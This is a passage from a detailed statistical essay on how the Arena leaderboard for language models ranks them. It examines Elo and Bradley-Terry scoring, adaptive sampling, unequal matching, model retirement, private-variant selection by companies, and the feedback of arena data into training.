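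Suppose two models, A and B, start with equal ratings and $K = 32$. If A wins the first ten games and B wins the next ten, A finishes about 130 points behind. If B's wins came first, A would finish about 130 points ahead. With $K = 4$, the gap would be only about 4 points.

Under the Elo formula, the effect of an early lucky run fades, because a higher rating means each further win adds fewer points and each loss subtracts more. This contradicts the suggestion in *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) that a model which does well on the first prompts may gain an advantage in later comparisons.

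In their main experiment, Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 games between two models and shuffled the same results into different orders. When the better model won 60% of the games, the ratings were stable even with a single order. When it won about 51%, the two models' ratings kept crossing, and a larger $K$ made this worse. They recommended averaging the ratings over at least 100 orders.

They found the same pattern in human judgements. Flan-T5-XXL, which beat a smaller Flan-T5 model 64% of the time, stayed ahead across the settings they tried. Two Dolly models split their games 51 to 49, and their ratings were volatile when computed from a single ordering of those games.

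Part of the instability near 50% comes from sampling error rather than from Elo. A thousand games leave a margin of error of about three percentage points, so no method could reliably identify a 51% favourite from them. Shuffling the games makes the ratings steadier but adds no information about which model is better.

A batch Bradley-Terry fit removes the order effect because it uses only the totals. If $c_{ij}$ is the number of times model $i$ beat model $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the fitted chance of that result, the fit maximises

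$$\sum_{i \neq j} c_{ij} \ln p_{ij}$$

Reordering the games leaves every $c_{ij}$ unchanged. At the maximum, each model's actual number of wins equals the number the fitted strengths predict for its battles. Two models that have each beaten the other ten times get equal scores, whatever the order of the games.

When LMSYS switched methods, the average ratings and the ranking hardly changed. The margins of error improved more. The old ones had been calculated by shuffling the games, which made them too wide.

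The batch fit removes only the effect of the order in which votes are processed. Early results still affect the data if they determine which battles take place later, and no calculation can recover the votes that are missing as a result.

### When ordinary confidence intervals fail

An ordinary 95% interval relies on the errors of an estimate following a bell curve whose width can be estimated from the data. This assumption becomes more accurate as votes accumulate under random sampling, but may not under adaptive sampling. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) proves that for standard bandit rules, the errors of ordinary least-squares estimates don't settle into a bell curve when two or more options tie for best. The intervals can then contain the true value less than 95% of the time. In the worst cases, they are unreliable even for very large samples, according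 to simulations in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (2021).

Ties can violate a stability condition that *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (2021) takes from earlier work. Roughly, the condition requires the amount of information that the rule collects about each option to become predictable. If one option is clearly best, the rule eventually concentrates on it. If two are equally good, luck can decide which one gets most of the samples, however long the process runs. This is a problem for leaderboards, where the top models are often nearly tied.

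The effect isn't always large. In the example with 1,000 initial battles, ordinary intervals would still contain the true score about 95% of the time. But when an interval missed, the estimated score would be too low about three times in five, instead of half the time.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* sets out conditions under which the errors in reweighted Bradley-Terry scores follow a bell curve in large samples, even if real votes don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The main conditions are that each pair's chance of selection stabilizes over time and never falls below a fixed minimum. LMSYS relied on similar conditions in 2024 for its estimates of pairwise win rates.

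Arena probably doesn't fully meet these conditions. They assume a fixed set of models, but Arena keeps adding and retiring models, and once a model is retired, any pair that includes it has zero chance of selection. The same paper proves that if a pair's chance of selection shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can improve at the usual speed.

For example, if a pair's chance of being the $t$-th battle is $1/\sqrt{t}$, it gets only about 2,000 of the first million battles. Halving the margin of error on its win rate then takes 16 times as many battles across the site, instead of the usual four. A retired model gets no new battles, so its margin stops shrinking. Its old votes remain usable, but if chance had left its score too low when it retired, new battles can't correct it.

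Intervals can also mislead people who check the ranking repeatedly, even if the sampling is random. Suppose someone compares two equally good models at ten evenly spaced points and announces a winner as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. They will wrongly announce one about 19% of the time. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) describes intervals and tests that stay valid however often people check the ranking.

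Statisticians can correct for adaptive sampling if they know the probability of each choice. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019) reweights the observations so that the errors follow a bell curve again, though it doesn't guarantee the narrowest possible intervals. Outsiders can't apply this to Arena without the sampling probabilities for each battle.

Arena could run a simpler check by drawing a tenth of its battles uniformly at random and publishing a second set of scores from those alone. Gemini 4 Argon had about 27,000 votes in November 2026. If 2,700 of a similar model's votes came from random battles, its second score would have a margin of about ±13 points. That is too wide to detect a bias of a few points in one model, but averaging the differences between the two scores across many models could show whether those that got fewer battles after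 a poor start score too low.

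## Opponents: what the score estimates when models are matched unequally

Even with unlimited votes from fair-minded users, a site's scores could depend on which models were matched against each other if real votes don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula well.

If votes follow it exactly, the mix of opponents doesn't bias the scores. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The formula then fixes how often A should beat C:

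$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.7}{0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3} \approx 0.845$$

One set of strengths predicts all three win rates correctly, so it remains the best fit even if A plays C far more often than it plays B. The mix of opponents changes only how precisely the strengths are estimated. When one model is 400 points stronger than the other, it wins 91% of the time, and each battle provides about a third as much information as a battle between equals.

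### Three models in a circle

Now suppose users prefer C to A 60% of the time, while A still beats B and B beats C 70% of the time. No set of strengths can reproduce these win rates, because A would have to be above B, B above C, and C above A. The calculation still produces scores, but they only approximate the win rates, and the pairs with the most votes influence them most.

If each of the three pairs has 100 battles, A wins 110 of its 200 battles, B wins 100 and C wins 90. The fit gives A about +23 points, B 0 and C about −23.

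If A meets C eight times as often as each other pair meets, 800 of every 1,000 battles are between A and C. A now wins 390 of its 900 battles, C wins 510 of its 900, and B still wins half. The fit gives A about −25 points and C about +25, so the order has reversed even though no user has changed their mind about any pair.

| A–C battles per battle of each other pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
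| 1 | +23 | 0 | −23 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −15 | 0 | +15 |
| 8 | −25 | 0 | +25 |

An arena could easily have an imbalance this large. If a site picks each leading model three times as often as an ordinary one, any two leading models meet about nine times as often as any two ordinary ones.

*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that ratings depend on who plays whom when A being likely to beat B, and B being likely to beat C, doesn't guarantee that A is likely to beat C. It also proves that exactly one set of ratings still fits best, so the software returns an ordinary-looking table even when the formula doesn't describe the votes.

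This can happen even when preferences aren't circular. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) splits the pattern of preferences into a part that one score per model can represent and a cyclic part that such scores can't. Preferences can have a cyclic part without forming an actual circle. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 80% of the time. A is the favourite against either rival. But if every pair meets 100 times, B wins 129 battles and A only 106, so the fit puts B first. A comes first only if A and B meet more than 12.5 times as often as the other pairs.

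### Making rare pairs count for more

The formula that LMSYS published in 2024 deals with unequal matching by weighting each vote. It chooses the strengths $\xi$ that minimise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{P(A_t)} \Big[-\ln p_\xi(\text{result of battle } t)\Big]$$

Here $A_t$ is the pair of models in battle $t$, $P(A_t)$ is the chance of drawing that pair, and $p_\xi$ is the probability of the actual result given the models' strengths. Without the fraction in front, this is an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

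In the eightfold example, the chance of drawing A and C is 0.8, so each of their votes has a weight of 1.25. Each of the other two pairs has a chance of 0.1, so its votes have a weight of 10. C's 480 wins over A become 600 weighted wins, and A's 320 become 400. A's 70 wins over B become 700. Each pair now has 1,000 weighted votes. In total, A has 1,100 weighted wins, B has 1,000 and C has 900. These are the same proportions as in the balanced case, so the fit again gives +23, 0 and −23.

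This correction works, but it can't supply the information the missing battles would have provided. The gap between A and B depends heavily on only 100 direct votes, and its margin of error is about 1.7 times as wide as it would be if the site had spread the 1,000 battles evenly.

These models have no true strengths in the Bradley-Terry sense, so the weights also don't show that their true strengths are +23, 0 and −23. LMSYS chose to estimate the scores that would result if every pair of models met equally often. A good reason for that choice is that the scores then rank the models by average win rate, with every opponent counting the same. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) notes that the number of wins is a strong norm for ranking balanced tournaments, and that the Bradley-Terry model extends it to unbalanced ones.

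But an equal mix of pairs depends on which models are on the list. If a developer adds an identical copy of C to the balanced example, A faces its hardest opponent twice. A's average win rate falls from 55% to 50%, while B's rises from 50% to 56.7% because B does well against both C and its copy. B takes first place with about +35 points, A falls to 0, and C and its copy have about −17 each. Reweighting can't prevent this, since every pair is already equally common. A company that enters several similar models can therefore change the order of its competitors, even if its own models gain little.

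### Arena's weights

LMSYS published the weighting formula in 2024, but it isn't clear how consistently the live ranking used weights before July 2025. Arena's changelog first mentions them on 23 July 2025, when it announced an "improved reweighting scheme" that weights battles inversely to how often they appear. The word "improved" suggests there was an earlier scheme. However, LMArena's announcement of the Arena-Rank code lists reweighting among the upgrades of "the past few months" to a codebase that replaced FastChat, the site's older public code. The short example published with LMArena's package doesn't resolve this, because it fits the scores without setting any weighting option.

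Arena's stated reason for the weights was that new models have fewer votes and retired models can't collect more. But a low vote count alone makes a score less precise, not unfair. The weights also make scores somewhat less precise, and Arena acknowledged that its new intervals were wider and would produce more ties. The benefit of the weights is that they protect against the kind of misfit in the three-model example.

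### Whether the scores "remain unbiased"

Arena's promise of unbiased scores holds only under three conditions, even with very large samples.

The weights must be based on the actual chance of drawing each pair. Arena's changelog describes weights based on how often battles appear. This is a reasonable substitute, since a pair with a 1% chance will make up close to 1% of a large sample. It works less well for rare pairs. If the weights are exactly inverse to the number of battles, five votes on one pair count as much as 5,000 on another, so a few unusual votes can move a score.

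Every pair of models must also have some chance of meeting, which is impossible if one is retired before the other is added. Arena's 427 text models make 90,951 possible pairs. Its 9.2 million votes average about 100 per pair, but many pairs were never on the site together.

Finally, the prompts and the voters must stay much the same over time. LMSYS's score formula gives each pair one probability, $P(A_t)$, whether the battle was in the model's first week or a year later. If a site shows a new model mostly in its first month, that month's prompts influence its score more than later ones. Correcting for this would require a separate weight for each period, and even that wouldn't work for a model with no recent votes.

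The claim is true for a fixed group of models that all keep meeting one another and answering the same mix of prompts, but Arena doesn't meet those conditions. The weights still remove much of the distortion that unequal sampling would cause among models that are active at the same time, and this correction matters most at the top of the ranking.

### How badly real votes fit

How much this matters depends on how far Arena's votes depart from the formula, and there are good reasons to expect some departure. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites earlier work that found the Bradley-Terry model a poor fit for matches among about 200 chess programs, and other work that criticised such models as descriptions of human preferences. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined win rates between selected models in an early Arena dataset. Users preferred GPT-4 to each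 of the others, but the win rates did not follow a consistent order throughout. Chance could explain some of the inconsistencies.

Bakshi and colleagues provide the most detailed test, using 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. They expected the formula to fail for similar models because of an effect choice theorists have known about since the 1960s. When two options are nearly identical, people compare them on the few details that differ, so a slightly better option can win quite reliably. When the options are very different, the result depends more on taste and is less predictable.

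The votes fit that expectation. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller relative, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of the 7,797 battles between them that didn't end in a tie, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. On Arena's scale, the first figure corresponds to a gap of about 105 points and the second to 73.

Bakshi and colleagues measured this with a multiplier $k$ on the gap between two models' strengths:

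$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = k_{ij}\,(\xi_i - \xi_j)$$

With ordinary Bradley-Terry, $k$ is 1 for every pair. They set it to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of relatives:

| Relationship | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

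A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. The timing of the battles doesn't explain the effect, because the multipliers hardly changed when Bakshi and colleagues gave every model a separate score each week, comparing only battles from the same week. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave weaker evidence of the same effect.

The treatment of ties matters more. These multipliers exclude ties. Counting each tie as half a win, as Arena does, lowers them to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06, so the misfit in Arena's published scores is probably about half as large as in the headline figures.

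This could have given new models a small advantage, because Arena often matches them heavily against their predecessors after launch. If a new version were 30 points better than the old one, judged by their results against everyone else, a multiplier of 1.37 would make the gap 41 points in their direct battles. If a third of the new model's battles were against its predecessor, an unweighted fit would put its score about 4 points too high. With Arena's treatment of ties, the error would be about 2 points. If the weights made the predecessor count as only one of 50 opponents, the error would be a small fraction of a point.

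Correcting for relatives barely changed the ranking. Models moved by 2.2 points on average, and none by more than 8. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.9999, and no two versions or sizes of the same model swapped places. About 89% of votes were between unrelated models, and the formula worked well on average for these. When Bakshi and colleagues compared the direct odds between two unrelated models with the odds implied by shared opponents, the slope was 0.99, close to the 1 that Bradley-Terry requires.

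Related models are a larger part of the competition at the top of the current table. Six of the ten leaders in late November 2026 were Anthropic's and three were Google's, so 18 of the 45 possible pairs matched two models from the same company. But a multiplier widens a gap in proportion to its size, and these gaps are small. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were five points apart, and even a multiplier of 1.37 would add only about two points.

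A slope near 1 can hide errors that cancel out across many pairs. In the 2024 data, results for individual pairs had 1.71 times the variance expected from chance alone. The 2,650 pairs in the main analysis averaged about 430 untied votes each, so the extra variation corresponds to an error of roughly two percentage points in a typical predicted win rate. Some of the extra variation could have come from users who voted many times, in which case the true error would be smaller. In the 2025 data, the variance was only 1.13 times the expected amount.

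The scores fit the three-model example much worse. With equal matching, they predict that A beats B 53% of the time, when the true figure is 70%, and the other two predictions are also off by about 17 percentage points. If the errors were only two percentage points, making A and C meet eight times as often would move each of their scores by about 6 points instead of 48. In a real arena, a model's errors against dozens of opponents would partly cancel, so the shift would usually be even smaller. Unequal matching could therefore swap the ranks of models with similar scores, but the 2024 votes give little reason to think it could move a weak model to the top.

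Bakshi and colleagues found larger shifts when they corrected the 2025 scores for the similarity of the models' answers. Some models moved by up to 21 points, mostly those whose answers were unlike the other models'. That is almost the whole gap between first and tenth place in November 2026, so a score can depend heavily on the choice of formula. The correction also changed how the fit handled ties, so it doesn't measure the effect of opponents alone.

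Extra votes can't correct this kind of error. In simulations based on their fitted model, Bakshi and colleagues estimated how often a new version would beat its predecessor. After 3,000 votes spread over other opponents, the estimate was still off by 2.7 percentage points, and nearly all of that error would have remained with unlimited votes. After 3,000 votes comparing the two versions directly, it was off by 0.9 points. A developer who wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one should therefore compare them directly.

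### Retirement when the prompts change

Retired models raise a harder problem, because all their votes come from the past. Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. Each model had its own strengths. B, for example, beat D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. The simulation had two phases of 1,000 battles each. Most prompts in the first phase were of the first kind, and the mix shifted towards the second kind in the second phase.

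In one run, all four models were present throughout, and in the other, D was retired after the first phase. Retiring D moved A and D down the ranking and B and C up.

The reason is easiest to see from B and D. Suppose 80% of the early prompts were of the first kind. B would then win 76% of its early battles with D:

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$$

If 80% of later prompts were of the second kind, B would win only 34% of its battles against D. But with D gone, those battles never happen, and the record includes only the earlier 76%. This makes B look too strong and D too weak, and the error spreads to the other models through their battles with B and D.

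Singh and colleagues calculated the scores with the FastChat code, so they did not test Arena's current weights. But those weights couldn't solve the problem, because D has no later votes to weight. The test is also limited because the models were extreme specialists and D was one of only four, so its retirement stopped half of the possible pairs from meeting. One retirement matters far less in an arena with hundreds of models, although many retirements could add up.

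Both conditions exist on the real site. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese prompts rose to 16.4% in March 2024 and fell to 6.2% by January 2025. When Arena began marking some scores as "preliminary" in September 2025, it said they might shift as "community prompts and votes evolve". In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores for code, images, documents and search using only votes from that month onwards, but gave no reason.

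Speakers of different languages may prefer different models. If English and Russian speakers' votes each follow the Bradley-Terry formula but with different model strengths, their combined votes generally won't follow it. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate rankings to about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models, using weights based on how often each pair appeared. Across language families, the five leading models' ranks differed from their overall ranks by 5 to 14 places on average, and Grok 4 came last among speakers of Afro-Asiatic languages.

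These differences probably exaggerate how much tastes vary. Moondra and colleagues included some groups with as few as 50 votes, or about two battles per model, which is far too few to rank 52 models. A better test would compare languages with thousands of votes each and predict votes that were not used in the fit. If large differences remained, a retired model's score would depend partly on which languages were common while it was active.

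Nobody seems to have shown that retiring models has distorted Arena's published ranking. The slope of 0.99 for unrelated models is mildly reassuring, because it comes from votes cast over 16 months, during which the prompts changed considerably. But it would not reveal a change that helped some models and hurt others by similar amounts.

Arena could check this by fitting a second set of scores to recent votes between active models only. The votes from September to November 2026 would give Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 margins of error of about 5 or 6 points, if most of their battles were against other active models. If the recent scores differed from the published ones by much more than that, a likely cause would be older votes cast under different conditions.

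### Keeping the models connected

Retirement could in principle leave two groups of models with no votes comparing a model in one group with a model in the other. The fit could then estimate gaps within each group but not the gap between them, because adding 500 points to every model in one group would fit the votes equally well.

A single link between two groups of models may not be enough. If every battle between the groups goes the same way, the fit can always improve by moving their scores further apart, so the gap grows without limit. *Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025) gives the exact requirement for a best fit to exist. However the models are divided into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other.

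Singh and colleagues also simulated this problem, with seven models and 2,000 battles. When all the models could meet, the fit recovered their true order. When the researchers restricted the pairings so much that the models split into groups with no battles between them, four of the seven ended up in the wrong places. The setup made this result almost inevitable, because the votes no longer contained enough information to order the models. The simulation shows what would go wrong on a site with badly connected pairings, but it doesn't show that Arena's pairings are badly connected.

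The available Arena data look well connected. In the 2024 votes that Bakshi and colleagues analysed, 2,650 of 8,256 possible pairs had at least 50 non-tied votes, so the average model met that threshold with about 41 opponents. In the 2025 data, 981 of 1,378 possible pairs had at least 30. New models also meet existing models, which had met earlier ones, and Arena keeps the old battles in its calculation, so the generations are linked. If that link had broken, the margins of error between generations should have become enormous, unless the software was adding a penalty that kept the scores from spreading far apart.

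A connected chain can still be a poor way to compare distant models. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may never have been matched or even shared an opponent, so the estimated gap between them depends on several intermediate comparisons, made with different prompts and voters. Small errors in the formula can add up across those comparisons. Two models that are on the site together and are frequently matched don't depend on such a chain, so neither kind of failure is likely to decide which of the current leaders ranks first.

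## Selection: publishing the best of several private versions

A company can enter several unreleased versions of a model in Arena under anonymous labels, wait for their scores, and release the one that did best. The winner's score will tend to be too high even with fair voters and evenly matched opponents, because a version can come first partly through luck.

### The highest of several scores

Suppose a company enters two identical copies of a model. Each is as likely to score above its true strength as below it. The higher score is too low only if both scores are, which happens one time in four, so it is too high three times in four. With ten copies, the highest score is too low one time in 1,024.

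Singh and colleagues prove the general result. If $F(x)$ is the chance that one copy scores at most $x$, then $F(x)^N$ is the chance that all $N$ copies do. On average, the highest score exceeds a single copy's score by

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big[F(x) - F(x)^N\big]\,dx$$

This is positive whenever there are at least two copies and their scores vary at all.

The size of the error depends on the number of votes. After 3,000 votes in evenly matched battles, a score's standard error is about 6.3 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points.

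| Identical copies tested | Expected error of the highest score, 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +6.2 | +3.6 |
| 10 | +16.9 | +9.8 |
| 27 | +22.0 | +12.7 |
| 50 | +24.7 | +14.3 |

The first few extra copies add the most. Going from one copy to ten adds more than twice as much as going from ten to 50.

An ordinary margin of error doesn't account for this selection. The 95% interval around the highest-scoring of ten identical copies would contain the true score about 78% of the time, and with 27 copies only about half the time.

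### Luck and real differences

Companies seldom test identical copies. Their variants differ in training data or settings, so some really are better than others, and picking the highest scorer also tends to pick a better model. If the variants' true strengths have a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{true}}$, the sampling error has a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$, and $c_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve, then the winner's score exceeds the average variant's true strength by

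$$c_N\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

This gain splits between real strength and luck in the ratio $\sigma_{\text{true}}^2$ to $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. The table shows the result for 27 variants with 3,000 votes each.

| Standard deviation of true strengths | Total gain in score | Real | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 points | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 points | 24 | 17 | 7 |
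| 20 points | 42 | 38 | 4 |

When the variants differ more, the total gain is larger but less of it is due to luck, because a clearly better variant can win without luck. More votes on the winner would reduce the last column towards zero and leave the "Real" column unchanged.

### Private variants in early 2025

Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images, for a total of 43.

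The team matched variants to companies by asking each variant who had trained it. For most of the 27 labels attributed to Meta, the answer was "Llama" or "Meta" many times, but seven of them produced those answers only 18 times in total. Other companies also build on Llama, as Nvidia did for a variant that called itself Llama Nemotron, so a few of the attributions could be wrong. The count could also be too low. The team couldn't identify the makers of 14 other labels, and it found six variants from Cohere, while LMArena counted nine over a slightly longer period.

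In its reply, LMArena didn't dispute the figure of 27. It rejected the charge that private testing was an "unstated policy", because it had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, but it promised to state explicitly that companies could test multiple variants. A small lab reading the earlier rules might not have realised that this was allowed.

Singh and colleagues report that Meta tested 27 private variants just before it released Llama 4, and that the model it then made public ranked second. This doesn't establish that Meta chose the best of the 27, because they had no access to the private scores and the variants may have been candidates for more than one release in the Llama 4 family.

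They also point to November 2024, when a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. A company is unlikely to develop two leading models from scratch within a week, so Google had probably been testing several versions in parallel. This evidence is indirect, and it can't show how much of either Google model's score was luck.

### Fifty points or eleven

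Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and recorded the highest score as the number of variants rose from 0 to 50. The paper's summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but its main text and an appendix report about 50 points from 20. These results are incompatible because more variants should produce a larger gain.

The smaller figure is probably the corrected one. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the platform's objections, attributes a 100-point gain to the simulation, which suggests an earlier version of the chart showed that gain. The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, gives no figure for the gain.

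LMArena objected that the simulation drew scores from bell curves with an "arbitrarily chosen" variance, and that this choice determined the result. Singh and colleagues' paper describes simulated battles and a Bradley-Terry fit, so the objection about bell curves may apply only to an earlier version. But LMArena is right that the choice of variance determines the result with either method. By the formula above, if each variant has 3,000 votes, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires the true strengths to have a standard deviation of about 26 points. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires about 65.

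LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. *Feedback on Figure 7* describes the simulated submissions as identical, so the gain comes entirely from luck. This is close to the 14 points in the first table. Ties explain part of the difference because they make the results less variable. If 23% of battles end in ties, as they did for Arena's leader in mid-November 2026, the 14 points fall to between 12 and 13.

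In their appendix, Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of up to 17.7 points from publishing the best of 50 identical variants. This overstates the average gain because they multiplied the standard error by $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, an upper limit on the expected maximum. For 50 variants, that limit is 2.80 standard errors, while the expected maximum is 2.25.

So the two sides mostly agree about luck. Of the 50 points in the simulation, about 3 would come from luck and the other 47 from real differences between the variants. LMArena regards those differences as harmless because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

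Voters really do prefer the winning model, which is a reasonable defence of its score but a weaker defence of comparisons between companies. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a company that tested many variants ranked above one that submitted only one, even though the second company's models were better on average. If variants' scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, a company testing 27 variants could average 30 points below a rival testing one and still expect to release the stronger model. The ranking would order the two released models correctly, but it would partly reflect how many versions each company could test.

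The size of this advantage depends on how much real variants differ, and there is very little public evidence on that. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists in Cohere's internal tests, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. The margin of error on the 38-point gap is about 34 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 70 points. LMArena has every private variant's score and could settle the question by publishing how widely each company's variants differed, without naming them.

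Even the 11 points that LMArena accepts would matter near the top of the ranking. In late November 2026, 11 more points would have moved the tenth-placed model up to fourth.

### Preliminary scores

Before these criticisms, LMArena listed a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. The votes that helped a company choose a variant could therefore also make up that variant's first public score. In its 2025 reply, LMArena said it planned to label such scores "provisional" until the model received another 2,000 votes after its release, but only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel.

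The rule that Arena introduced on 18 September 2025 covers more models. Any model that was tested anonymously before its release has a "preliminary" score until it has "enough fresh votes". This closes the loophole for companies that test ten variants or fewer, but Arena no longer specifies how many votes are enough.

Arena's current policy lets companies test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints". Arena tests each variant until it has at least 1,000 votes or the company withdraws it, then gives the company the results privately. The policy sets no fixed limit on the number of variants and doesn't require the scores of unreleased ones to be published. If a company wants a score listed before the official release, it must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ.

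If Arena discards the private votes and scores the published variant only on fresh ones, its good luck in private testing does not, on average, raise its public score. The company can still use the private votes to learn which variant is best. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, make discarding these votes a condition of their argument that private testing can be harmless.

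Arena's policy doesn't specify whether it discards those private votes. If it keeps them, new votes only gradually reduce the error from selecting a lucky variant. The best of 27 identical variants with 3,000 private votes each would start about 12.7 points too high. The error would fall to 7.6 points after 2,000 new votes and to 1.7 after 20,000. The "preliminary" label warns readers about this error but doesn't reduce it.

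Discarding the private votes widens a score's margin of error, which may be why Arena hasn't committed to it. The margin is about ±15 points with the 2,000 fresh votes alone, compared with about ±10 with all 5,000. For a model chosen from many similar variants, the wider margin is worth accepting because the score based on all the votes is probably too high. Arena has already discarded older votes in this way for some of Claude Fable 5's scores.

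The current rules therefore remove most of the luck from the scores of models that stay on the site for months, but a score at launch may still include it. The rules also don't reduce the advantage that comes from real differences between the versions.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every private variant's score and limit each company to, for example, three variants at a time. Publishing all the scores would let readers see how many variants a company had tested and allow for luck in the best score. The limit would be less effective on its own, because a company could still test 27 variants in nine rounds of three.

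### Several copies in public

Companies can also benefit from luck without private testing by releasing several nearly identical models and promoting whichever ranks highest. Preliminary scores don't prevent this, because all the votes are cast after release.

Hays and colleagues call each extra copy a "lottery ticket". If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies, there are 14 models and that company's chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. An extra copy also changes the other models' scores. But Hays and colleagues prove that with enough models and votes, this effect is too small to cancel the benefit if the copied model has a realistic chance of winning and the company isn't already certain to win.

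They also ran simulations using Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. Some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards with few votes per pair of models, such as those for coding and expert questions, and for models with many close rivals. Seven places can therefore represent only a few points, and many of these moves would fall within Arena's published margins of error.

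Hays and colleagues propose asking each company to rank its own models in advance. No model could then score higher than one that its company had ranked above it. Suppose two identical copies score 1510 and 1522. If the company ranked the first copy higher, the second copy's score drops to 1510. If it ranked the second higher, both scores stay the same. The company can't know beforehand which copy will score higher, so its best score averages 1516, the mean of the two scores.

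The rule could also penalise a good model because another model that the company ranked above it scored poorly by chance. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest a version that applies the company's order only when the two models' margins of error overlap.

### Entries instead of early success

A company that publishes the best of several private versions gains its advantage from the number of versions it enters. This doesn't require the feedback from early downloads to later ones seen in MusicLab. The nearest equivalent there would be a band that uploaded 27 recordings of a song and then deleted all but the most downloaded one.

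This could become cumulative advantage if a high rank helped a company enter more variants the next time, for example by attracting investment. That may happen to a start-up, but the three companies with the most private variants in early 2025 were Meta, Google and Amazon, which could afford to train many versions of a model whatever their rank.

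## Training data: how exposure can make a model better at winning votes

Developers also learn from battles what people ask and sometimes which answers they prefer. A company that trains its next model on this data may produce one that voters really do like better. Extra votes correct a lucky score, but they wouldn't remove this advantage, because voters would actually prefer the new model's answers. Of all the ways exposure can raise a score, this is the closest to true cumulative advantage.

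The loop would work like this:

1. A model takes part in battles, and its developer collects the prompts and perhaps the votes.
2. The developer trains on this data, or uses it to decide what other data to train on.
3. The developer's next model wins more battles.
4. Arena shows that model more often because it ranks highly, so the developer collects more data.

In a 2025 post introducing the company, LMArena confirmed that it gave part of its data back to developers to help them improve their models. It considers it a good outcome when models better suit people's preferences.

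Since most models don't change after release, the benefit usually goes to a model's successor.

### What developers receive

A developer that runs a model on its own servers gets the prompts that arena users send to it. Singh and colleagues analysed 197,217 single-turn conversations that reached Cohere this way between November 2024 and April 2025. These requests don't include the user's vote or the rival model's answer. The developer of an open model that runs on someone else's servers may not even get the prompts.

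LMArena's 2025 *Privacy Policy* let the companies behind the models use personal information that users shared to provide the service and "for other purposes". Arena's 2026 *Privacy Policy* still gives those companies access to such information.

Developers can get votes and rivals' answers only from Arena. Under the 2024 rules, when a company tested an unreleased model, LMSYS gave it the model's rating and up to 20% of the votes. Developers could also ask for early access to their own models' battles, sometimes with the opponents' names hidden. LMSYS planned to publish the same data later, so these developers mainly gained time. It limited the public releases to 20% of its data to reduce the risk of models overfitting, or getting better at this test without improving more generally.

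In both 2026 versions of its policy, Arena promises conversation data to companies that test unreleased models, "to help them improve their models". Neither version limits the amount or commits Arena to publishing the same conversations later. Arena removes personal details before sharing the data.

Companies can also pay for feedback. LMArena's *AI Evaluations* introduced a service that includes detailed analysis of a model's results, representative samples of the feedback and agreed delivery dates. LMArena described the samples as a way to audit the results, but it also promoted the service as a way to improve models. Constantin reports that revenue from the service, which depends on how much customers use it, more than tripled between December 2025 and June 2026.

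Paid evaluation weakens the link between rank and data, because a company with a low-ranked model can buy feedback too. It also favours companies with more money, although LMArena offers flexible prices to non-profits and developers of open-weight models.

### Three training mixes

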